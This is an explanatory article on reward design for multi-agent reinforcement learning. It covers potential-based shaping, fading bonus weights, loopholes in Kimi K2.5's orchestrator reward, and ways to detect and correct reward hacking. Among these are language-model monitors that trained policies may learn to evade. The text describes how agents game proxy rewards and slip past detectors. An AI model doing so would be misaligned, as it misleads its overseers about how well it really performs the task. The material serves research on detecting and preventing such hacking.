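The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. If Φ is 0 at A and 1 at B, moving to B earns 0.9 and moving back costs 1. The cost comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 and cancels the gain exactly. Starting from A, the discounted totals are:

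| Behaviour | Bonus of +1 for each move to B | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay there | 1 | 0 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 5.3 | 0 |

The middle row comes to 0 because the agent loses 0.1 on each step it spends at B, and these losses eventually add up to the 0.9 it gained by moving there.

The same cancellation happens on any path. The first three shaping rewards are:

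| Step | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 1 | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 2 | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

In the last column, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps it comes to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

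If the task never ends, the first part shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The rule that final states must have zero potential is easy to overlook. Suppose Φ counts the crates a robot has stacked, and the episode ends with five on the stack. If the final state keeps its potential of 5, the robot keeps the reward it received for those crates, and the potential acts as a bonus for stacking. If the final potential is zero, the last step cancels that reward.

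A reward that adds up to the same total for every policy can still help, because it arrives earlier than the reward for success. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps its value estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential Φ for the initial estimates, as a first guess that experience gradually corrects. This holds for the usual rules for choosing actions, such as mostly taking the one with the highest estimate.

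### The theorem for several agents

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extended the guarantee to Markov games in which each agent has its own reward and potential. If all the shaping rewards are potential differences, the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. This is because, with the other agents' policies fixed, shaping changes agent i's return by −Φ_i(s₀) whatever agent i does, so a change of policy increases agent i's return in the shaped game exactly when it does in the original.

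Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had proved this part in 2011. Lu and colleagues added the converse that a shaping reward without this form can change the equilibria in some games, though not necessarily in all. The Overcooked bonuses, for example, rewarded events, and one of them made worthless soups worth collecting.

The guarantee preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. The two warehouse robots both hurry because each gains 1 by hurrying. A bonus of 1.5 for yielding would make both yield, but that bonus isn't a potential difference. Their game lasts one step, so a potential-based reward would give a robot the same amount whether it hurried or yielded, and both would still hurry.

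Potential-based shaping also preserves a ranking produced by wrong weights. When the designer gave safety a weight of only 0.2, the single robot's three policies scored 6, 7.8 and 9.6. If the starting state has a potential of 2, shaping lowers each score by 2, to 4, 5.8 and 7.6, and the unsafe policy still ranks first. Shaping therefore can't correct a flawed reward, because a correction has to change how the policies rank.

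### Where the guarantee stops

Most games have several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) summarizes later work by Devlin and others as showing that shaping doesn't change the equilibria but may improve or worsen performance, depending on the task and on the hints in the potential.

A misleading potential usually only slows a single agent down, because the best policy doesn't change and the agent can find it if it keeps exploring. With several agents, it can also change which equilibrium they reach, because they adapt to one another's early mistakes. In a version of the stag hunt, each hunter first walks either to the forest, where the stag is, or to a field of hares. If both start out choosing the forest 95% of the time, hunting the stag earns 3.3 on average and hunting hares earns 2.9, so they learn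 to hunt the stag. A potential that favours the field gives them an early reward for going there. If this reward lowers their chance of choosing the forest to 90% before they learn that they lose it again on leaving the field, the stag earns 2.6 and the hares 2.8, so both drift towards hunting hares. Both hunting hares was also an equilibrium of the original game, so the theorem still holds, but each hunter ends up with 1 instead of 4.

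The shaping and the learning algorithm must also use the same discount factor. Ritz and colleagues trained up to eight agents to take items between machines in a simulated factory. In most experiments, they used a factor of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning. An agent then in effect earns 5% of the potential of every state it enters, so it gains by staying where the potential is high. In the example with A and B, moving to B and staying there would be worth 1 instead of 0.

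Ritz and colleagues ran an experiment with matching factors and concluded that the mismatch made little practical difference in their case. But their experiments don't test the theorem, because they used potential differences as the whole reward, with no original reward to preserve. A reward made only of strictly potential-based terms would give every policy the same return.

Designers may want to revise a potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this also leaves the equilibria unchanged, as long as the potential added when an agent enters a state equals the potential subtracted when it leaves that state. Bahrpeyma points out that this condition can fail in algorithms that store past steps and learn from them again later. If the algorithm updates the potential of the state entered but keeps the old value for the state left, the added and subtracted potentials no longer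 cancel.

Finally, the theorem concerns the exact equilibria of a game, not what a neural network learns in a limited time. It rules out the possibility that the shaping reward has changed the equilibria, but the network may still fail to find any of them. If the potential keeps changing, the network also has to learn from rewards that keep changing.

### Rewards that keep outcomes in the same order

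Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, prove a guarantee for rewards that need not be potential differences. If an agent's reward is replaced with another that ranks every possible course of events in the same order, the agent's best policies stay the same, provided the environment has no randomness and the other agents' policies are fixed. They conclude that if this is true for every agent, the Nash equilibria stay the same too.

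In the stag hunt, a hunter's four possible payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and −10. Raising the payoff for hunting the stag alone from −10 to 0.5 doesn't change their ranking, and both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are still equilibria. But the stag is now the better choice whenever the other hunter goes for it with a probability above 1/3, instead of 11/12. Learners are therefore much more likely to settle on hunting the stag together, which is the better equilibrium.

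The example also shows that the result doesn't extend to equilibria in which agents randomise. In the original game, the hunters are in equilibrium if each hunts the stag with probability 11/12, but after the change they no longer are. The proof requires each agent to face a deterministic environment, which it doesn't if its partners randomise.

Abboud and Gal built a training method on this idea. A neural network learns to predict which of two recorded episodes earned more of the original, rare reward, and its output provides a reward at every step. Training alternates between the agents and the network. In a grid where agents had to get past one another, the method made learning more efficient as rewards became rarer and the number of agents grew.

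When the agents explored too little, however, they and the learned reward reinforced each other's errors, and the agents fell into repetitive cycles. More exploration reduced the problem. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes a perfect ranking. It also requires episodes that tie under the original reward to tie under the learned one. A rare reward gives all failed episodes the same score, so a learned reward that favours a near miss over a hopeless attempt violates this condition, even though such distinctions help agents learn.

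### Fading the weights to zero

A designer can also use any bonus and gradually reduce its weight to zero. By the end, the agents are training on the original reward alone, so the original equilibria apply again. In the example with A and B, going back and forth is worth 5.3 times the weight of the bonus, so it beats the goal, which is worth 4, until the weight falls below about 0.76.

The agent may not discover that the goal has become the better option if it has stopped exploring by then. Early habits can also last, as Willis and colleagues found when agents that had already learned to be selfish needed more reward sharing before they would cooperate. When there are several equilibria, fading the bonus has the same weakness as using a potential, because the bonus influences which policies the agents have when the final stage begins.

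### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used fading weights to train Kimi K2.5, a large language model that it released in early 2026. The model can act as an orchestrator, which splits up a task and creates other agents, called subagents, to work on the parts at the same time. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the orchestrator's reward as

reward = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

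Here r_perf measures success at the whole task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish depends on how many of them complete their subtasks.

The first bonus addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself instead of delegating. But an orchestrator can collect this bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and added the second bonus to prevent it, since subagents that don't finish earn nothing extra.

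The second bonus has a loophole of its own, which Moonshot doesn't discuss in its account of the reward. An orchestrator can hand out subtasks so easy that every subagent finishes. It can even do the real work alone and create the others for show. The table illustrates this with invented scores, each between 0 and 1:

| Behaviour | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Reward, both weights 0.5 | Reward, both weights 0 |
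|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divides the task properly | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 0.6 |
| Works alone, adds trivial subtasks | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When both weights are 0.5, work that only looks parallel earns the most reward. Dividing the task properly earns the most once both weights fall below about 0.12. Moonshot reduced both weights to zero over the course of training so that the final policy would be optimized for the task itself.

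It also limited how long the orchestrator could take, measured in critical steps. At each stage, these are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose a task involves reading 12 documents, at 10 steps each. If the orchestrator uses one step to give three documents to each of four subagents, the total is 31 critical steps. If it gives nine to one subagent and one to each of the others, the total is 91. Under this measure, creating more subagents helps only if it shortens the longest job. But adding 40 trivial subagents would leave the total at 31, so the measure doesn't discourage waste.

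On WideSearch, a test of gathering information from many sources, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with about 73% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. Accuracy and parallel work both rose steadily during training. How much the bonuses contributed is unclear, because the limit on critical steps and the choice of training tasks also favoured parallel work. The K2.5 results also can't show how fading works when several agents learn together, because only one agent was learning. Moonshot kept the subagents fixed to avoid unstable training and the problem of deciding which agent deserved credit.

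Moonshot's account of the reward gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂, no schedule for reducing them, and no formulas for the two bonuses. The announcement on Kimi's website repeats the equation and adds only that training favours parallel work early and task success later. Outsiders therefore can't check how large the bonuses were compared with task success, or how long the orchestrator trained without them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats its scale as a company claim nobody has independently reproduced.

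Other developers have published more detail about their rewards. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains a model to take several actions in parallel, lists weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 for the three parts of its reward. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds up task success, correct format, diversity and efficiency without separate weights. Half of its diversity term is a bonus for parallel work, which depends on whether the number of calls per round passes a threshold. Further calls past the threshold don't increase the bonus, which limits how much reward an orchestrator can collect by making unnecessary calls.

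There is some evidence that parallel work is an imperfect proxy for speed. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared language models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but saved no more time than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This doesn't prove that the training bonus had a lasting effect on Kimi's behavior, because the models differ in many other ways.

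Moonshot kept the training method for the next version, K2.6. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, K2.6 can direct up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps, compared with 100 subagents and about 1,500 steps for K2.5. Kimi (2026) left training details to a separate technical report when it launched the later K3.

### Training on the result alone

The simplest way to avoid distorting a reward is to add nothing to it. OpenAI Five's designers tried this in a small experiment that stopped far below championship level. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) took the approach much further in a simpler game. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory and armies across a grid, most of which they can't see, and the first to capture the other's base wins. The agent received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward,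 although its practice games averaged about 730 turns.

After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, the best earlier learning agent, whose designers had used potential-based shaping. It lost the other game because of a connection failure.

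Those results don't isolate the effect of shaping, because the two agents differed in other ways. Straka and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with four pairs of smaller training runs. One run in each pair also received a potential-based reward, with this potential:

Φ = 0.3 × (army advantage) + 0.3 × (land advantage)

Each advantage is measured on a logarithmic scale from −1 to 1. The army advantage reaches 1 when the agent's army is 1.6 times the opponent's, and the land advantage reaches 1 when its land is 1.3 times the opponent's. An agent that builds up both leads gains 0.6 in reward, but it loses that reward if it loses the leads. OpenAI Five's heroes, by contrast, kept the reward for gold they later lost.

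Straka and colleagues measured the difference in Elo, a rating scale based on game results:

| Training iterations | Average lead of the shaped runs (Elo) | Games won by the shaped runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (about 24 hours) | 149 | 75% |
| 10,000 (about 48 hours) | 93 | 65% |

The shaped runs were behind on average for the first 1,500 iterations. By the end, they led by 152 and 219 in two of the four pairs and were level in the other two. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much experience as these runs. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to keep shrinking with more training. They didn't test this, and four pairs with such different outcomes can't establish a trend.

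Shaping mattered more for zero v3. Its designers reported that the agent trained without shaping settled into an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit, and that the shaped version won 71.9% of games against it. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the game's equilibria and not what an agent learns from limited training.

The new agent did get another kind of help. In the full game, the two bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never captures one by chance. Straka and colleagues therefore started training with the bases two to six steps apart and increased the distance over five stages. This changes the starting positions instead of the reward, but it works much like fading a helper reward's weight to zero, because the last stage is the real game.

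Leaving out shaping is also unusually safe in Generals.io. Every game ends in a clear result, so the designers didn't need a proxy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give a player the same expected result, so the agents can't settle on a worse one as the stag hunters can. Straka and colleagues' simulator also supports team games and free-for-alls, but they have not yet trained agents on either.

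## How can a designer detect that the weights are being exploited?

The Generals.io agent's designers could count its wins, so they would soon have noticed if the reward had stopped producing them. A designer without such a score has to look for indirect signs. Some appear before training starts, when a bad weight is also easiest to fix.

### Weights as exchange rates

Any two weights determine how much of one outcome offsets another. In OpenAI Five's reward table, a hero loses 1 by dying and gains 0.006 for each unit of gold, so about 167 units of gold offset one death. These two weights therefore favor dying to gain 200 gold, and the designer can ask someone who knows the game whether a good player would make that trade. That person may well have an opinion on the trade even if they have none on whether the weight on gold should be 0.006 or 0.004.

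A designer working out the value of an event has to count every reward it triggers. A hero's death also gives gold and experience to its killer, and the designers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so the full penalty for a death can differ from 167 units. The relative values of events can also change during a game. The designers scaled down every reward except the one for the result as the game went on, so a win was worth 5 deaths at the start and about 23 after 30 minutes.

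With several agents, a designer needs to calculate how each trade-off affects both the agent making it and the group. The two hurrying robots had a weight of 1 on delay, which matched what the designer thought delay was worth, so checking that weight alone would not have revealed a problem. But hurrying raises the robot's own reward by 1 while leaving the pair worse off by 1, and a designer can work that out without training anything.

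### Sanity checks for driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, carried out this kind of audit on published work. They reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving, and examined 10 of them closely, largely by corresponding with the papers' authors. They used eight checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 examined closely separated it from the true reward |
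| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate only reasonable risks? | None of 9 did |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases |
| Does it leave out something important? | No count |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
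| Does the paper specify the problem fully? | 1 of 10 did |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. For the third, they calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured staying parked. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns −50. Driving and staying parked earn the same total reward if the car crashes once for every five completed trips, or once every 55 km. For the reward to favour driving only when crashes are more than 500,000 km apart, the crash penalty would have to be about 500,000.

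The most cautious of the nine rewards would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world risk is beside the point.)

Knox and colleagues argue that a designer need not keep the penalty low for fear that a heavy one will teach an untrained agent never to move. Training can start from a competent policy, or the designer can raise the penalty to its true value as the driving improves.

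More recent rewards can fail the same check. The self-play driving reward from 2025 gives 1 for arriving and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. If a collision ended the trip halfway, the average reward for driving would be zero at one crash per 1.25 trips' worth of distance. The check shows that the collision penalty is too small, but cars trained on this reward may still drive safely if crashes are easy to avoid.

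Trial and error also fits the weights to one algorithm and one length of training, so they may not suit the final agent if the designer trains it for longer. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money instead. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

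Designers usually judge a reward by training an agent on it and watching the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a designer can then reject a good reward because training failed, or accept a bad one because the test was too easy. Suppose a user ranks three places A, B, C from best to worst, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so the error appears only if A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

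They proposed a distance between rewards, called EPIC, that requires no training. The calculation first removes any difference that potential-based shaping could explain. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions, which are steps from one state to the next:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 1. In the warehouse, suppose that deliveries and safety depend only on the robot's action and vary independently by equal amounts. A safety weight of 0.2 is then at distance 0.29 from the true reward. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 are both at a distance of about 0.16, but the robot follows the best policy at 0.51 and the worst at 0.49. The distance measures the error in the weights, so a designer can't use it to tell how close they are to a threshold.

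Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between the proxy and the true reward limits how much true return an optimal policy for the proxy can lose, but the limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the distance, multiplied by the typical size of a reward. At a distance of 0.29, the limit is at least 464 typical rewards, while receiving a typical reward at every step forever gives a discounted total of only 100.

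Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies, which training seldom reaches. Their own distances also use the environment's dynamics. If an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a reward of 1 either way, so a STARC distance treats the two rewards as identical. A small STARC distance limits the worst loss from any policy change that raises the proxy reward, and a large one guarantees that some such change does substantial harm. In experiments, STARC distances also tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC did.

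EPIC and STARC compare a proxy with a true reward, which most designers don't have. Designers can still use these measures to compare candidate proxies with one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest that rewards built by different methods are more likely to be right if they agree.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

The trajectory alignment coefficient replaces the true reward with human judgements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to compare pairs of trajectories (records of what happened in an episode), then check whether the reward ranks each pair the same way. Without ties, the coefficient is

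(pairs ranked alike − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

It ranges from −1 to 1, and potential-based shaping doesn't change it as long as the trajectories are infinite and start at the same point.

In the warehouse, a person who prefers B to A and A to C supplies three ranked pairs. With a safety weight of 0.2, the reward ranks one pair correctly and two incorrectly, so it scores −0.33. A weight of 0.6 scores 0.33 and a weight of 0.9 scores 1, but a full search picks B with either of these last two weights. So a low score doesn't prove that training will end badly. A high score can also hide a serious fault, because a reward that misranks one pair in 15 still scores 0.87, even if that pair is the one with the crash.

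In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient increased by 41% the rate at which they selected rewards that trained good policies. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder task, in which 11 practitioners tuned all eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and 20% when they had not.

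However, the groups had only six and five members. The reported average and standard error for the group of five match one complete success and four complete failures, in which case one more success would have doubled the average. Designers with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

The coefficient takes little computation, so designers can use it to screen rewards that would take a long time to test. In the racing game Gran Turismo, fully training one agent takes about ten days. For *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many rewards and trained agents only on those with the highest coefficients. A second model supplied the preferences, based on videos of earlier agents, so any mistakes it made affected the filter. The first round could not be filtered because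 there were no preferences yet.

### Why these measures don't carry over to several agents

EPIC, STARC and the alignment coefficient all assume a single agent, and nobody appears to have published a version of any of them for Markov games. Applying them to each agent in turn can give the wrong answer. If we treat the two robots' joint action as one action and sample all four combinations equally, the EPIC distance between robot A's difference reward and the group's total reward is 0.38. That is larger than the distance for the warehouse proxy with its fivefold error, even though the difference reward aligns robot A perfectly. This happens because the distance counts the effects of robot B's choices, which robot A can't change.

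A better comparison includes only what each agent can change. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) defines a distance between a game and a single function, based on how much an agent's gain from changing its own policy can differ from the change in that function. If the function is the group's total, the distance is 2 for the robots' original rewards, because hurrying adds 1 to a robot's reward and subtracts 1 from the total, and 0 for their difference rewards. The concept was developed for analyzing equilibria, not for auditing rewards, and calculating the distance over all policies would be impractical in a large game.

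*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives a related bound. If every agent's proxy is within ε of its true reward at each step, then at an equilibrium of the proxy game no agent can gain more than 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return by deviating alone. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2. It doesn't rule out a poor equilibrium.

### What to record during training

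Once training begins, the most useful check is to plot the proxy reward beside a held-out measure that approximates the intended objective and is never part of the reward. Pan and colleagues used the true reward in their simulators, and OpenAI Five's designers used a skill rating. If the proxy keeps rising while the held-out measure falls, the designer has found the turning point that early-stopping rules are meant to anticipate. A designer who tries many weights and keeps the ones that score best on this measure also favors weights that benefit from its errors, so the final test needs a different measure.

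The designer can also record each reward term separately, with almost no extra effort. In the warehouse, the designer would have seen safety fall from 5 to 4 to −2 while the proxy rose. The correlation between the proxy and the held-out measure is a weaker signal. Pan and colleagues found that it was lower in trained policies than early in training, but usually still high.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six automatic detectors. One raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5, and another when the ratio between them leaves its normal range. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of the alarms were correct and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking.

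Those figures depend on how common hacking was. The experts found it in 21.3% of episodes, which implies about 375 correct alarms and 103 false ones. If hacking occurred in only 1% of episodes, the same detectors would produce about seven false alarms for every correct one. The two detectors that contributed most need the true reward, which a designer who has it could plot directly instead. Shihab and colleagues mention features for multi-agent environments, but describe none of their 15 test environments as multi-agent.

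A designer can sweep the weights to check whether the chosen values are close to a threshold. The designer halves and doubles each weight in turn, retrains, and looks for jumps in the held-out measure. With seven weights and five random seeds, this takes 70 extra runs. To avoid retraining, the designer can instead save the policies found during training, with their unweighted totals for each term, and recalculate their scores under other weights. For policies A, B and C, this would reveal the switch at 0.5.

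Rescoring can't reveal a policy that training never found. It is also less reliable with several agents, because new weights would change how every agent behaves, and an agent may no longer be able to reach the totals it achieved with partners trained on the old weights.

### Comparing a trained policy with a trusted one

When the true reward is unavailable, a designer may still have an older policy that people have checked and accepted. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, to test whether comparing a new policy with such a policy can expose reward hacking. Their detectors run the new policy and, at regular intervals, measure how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are in the current situation. They then take either the average of these distances over the episode or their range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

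One measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two policies choose alike and about 0.69 if they never choose the same action. If one policy brakes 90% of the time and the other 10%, it is 0.37. The Hellinger distance is a similar measure. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one, where 50% is chance:

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
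|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, wrong measure | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean Jensen-Shannon detector did best on the bottleneck task, at 88.9%, and slightly worse than chance on COVID-19, at 45.2%. Both figures are imprecise because they come from few comparisons. The bottleneck set has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so 88.9% is 24 correct comparisons out of 27. The COVID-19 figure is 19 out of 42, only two fewer than expected by chance.

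On the COVID-19 task, the range did far better than the average. A likely reason is that the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly in how early they imposed restrictions, and averaging over 200 days dilutes a difference that lasts only a few days. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which detector to trust.

These detectors measure how different a policy's behaviour is, not how harmful it is, so a policy that has found a better way to drive looks as suspicious as one that has found a loophole. To tell the two apart, Knox and colleagues suggest making the smallest change to a recorded episode that removes the suspicious behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the worse episode has the higher return, the reward is probably at fault. The incentive diagnostic for Overcooked automates a one-step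 version of this test.

Polynomaly includes no task with several learners. Comparing agents one by one could miss a failure of coordination. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and use a shared signal, which the detector doesn't record, to decide who goes first. Under the trusted policies exactly one robot goes, and under the new ones both go or both wait, with equal probability. Each robot goes half the time in both cases, so the individual divergences are 0, but the divergence between the joint actions is 0.69, the maximum. A detector for several agents has to compare their joint behaviour, and the number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team.

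### Language models as monitors

If the agents are language models, another model can read their transcripts and look for cheating. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets, 92,761 rows in all, to test how well models do this without special training. The benchmark keeps each dataset's own labelling scheme, so an average score would mix several definitions of reward hacking.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Polynomaly in treating hacks as anomalies. It presents a group of attempts, as a training algorithm such as GRPO would produce them, and varies the proportion that are honest. This matters because if six of eight attempts share a hack, the two honest ones are the anomalies. This could happen when hacks spread between agents.

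A monitor that scores well on a fixed benchmark may do worse once training rewards whatever it misses. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that static benchmarks are insufficient because policies and their evaluators adapt to each other. Pan and colleagues likewise warn that a detector used in training has to withstand attempts to evade it.

### Changing partners and team size

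Agents that behave well with their usual partners can still have bad rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi show that observing one equilibrium reveals little about the agents' rewards. Two hunters who always hunt the stag together might have the rewards of the original stag hunt, in which each would switch to hares if the other did, or they might have rewards that make the stag the best choice whatever the other does. Pairing one of them with a partner that hunts hares would distinguish the two cases.

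Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a similar result for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. The follower's reward is a weighted sum with known terms and unknown weights. In some games, the leader can't learn enough to choose a good policy by watching the follower respond to one fixed policy, no matter how long it watches. Suppose rangers always patrol the north of a park and poachers stay in the south. The poachers may fear the patrols or prefer the southern animals, and the rangers can find out which only by patrolling somewhere else.

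Bergerault and colleagues choose the leader's policies to be as informative as possible. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the error takes about four times as many interactions. Their guarantee covers two players in a repeated one-step game, not a full Markov game.

A designer can apply the same idea by pairing agents from different training runs. Five runs of a two-agent task give 5 original pairs and 20 new ones. The new pairs may do worse only because their agents learned different conventions, such as which side to pass on, in which case the proxy and the held-out measure should both fall. If the proxy stays high while the held-out measure falls, the agents are probably exploiting the reward.

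Testing with more and fewer agents than in training can expose weights that suit only one team size. For example, the delay weight of 2 worked for two hurrying robots but not for one alone.

### Looking for profitable deviations

Another test freezes all the agents but one and trains that one further. Freihaut and Ramponi measure the largest gain any single agent can make this way, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. A large gain in proxy reward means the agents haven't settled, so it is too early to compare weights. A small gain is weaker evidence that they have settled, because the extra training may miss the best deviation.

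The designer should also check what each deviation does to the group's total:

| Starting point | Deviation | Change in own reward | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots hurry | One yields | −1 | +1 |
| Both hunters hunt hares | One hunts the stag | −11 | −9 |
| Both hunters hunt hares | Both hunt the stag | +3 each | +6 |

The robots are at an equilibrium of their proxy rewards, but either could improve the total by yielding, which suggests that the rewards are at fault. The hunters pass both single-agent tests, so a designer can find out that they could do better only by testing a joint deviation. Testing every pair in a team of ten takes 45 training runs, and larger groups take many more.

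Freezing the other agents' policies also makes some deviations look better than they are. Bergerault and colleagues note that measures of this kind ignore how other agents will react. A car that learns to push into gaps may gain while the others keep yielding, then lose that gain once they learn to close the gaps. The designer can check whether the gain lasts by letting the other agents resume training after the deviation and measuring the total again.

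## How can badly chosen weights be corrected?

When a designer finds agents exploiting a weight, the usual response is to change the number and train again. This can work, but every change needs a new training run, and the new weight may suit only one algorithm or team size. Researchers have developed four more systematic approaches, which differ in what the designer has to supply:

| Approach | What the designer supplies | Learners in the main experiments |
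|---|---|---|
| Limit how far training can go | A trusted policy | One |
| Treat the stated weights as evidence | A setting where the weights worked, or people's comparisons | One for reward repair, several for preference learning |
| Let an outer process choose the weights | A score for the final result | Up to 2,000 |
| Avoid fixing the weights | Limits or ranges, or a choice made later | Several for limits, one for ranges |

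### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can leave the weights alone and limit how far training moves the policy from a base policy, a known, acceptable policy such as a model of ordinary human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how people choose one. A designer who rewards average speed, for example, has ordinary traffic in mind, where higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The paper therefore calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, a positive number, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

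Their main theorem limits how bad the outcome can be. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, and t its gain in true return, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

t ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action there. It is calculated by dividing the square of the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair by the base policy's share, adding up the results and subtracting 1. If cars stand still on a ramp 1% of the time under the base policy, a new policy that raises this to 10% gives a χ² of 0.82, and one that raises it to 50% gives 24. Raising a common behaviour from 50% to 60% gives only 0.04. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, the theorem gives no guarantee.

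With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the amount subtracted is 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, but a proxy gain of 0.2 doesn't guarantee any. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², and the theorem guarantees improvement only if the gain is more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. The fraction is 60% for r = 0.8 and 95% for r = 0.3, so a weak proxy's gain must be close to the maximum to guarantee improvement.

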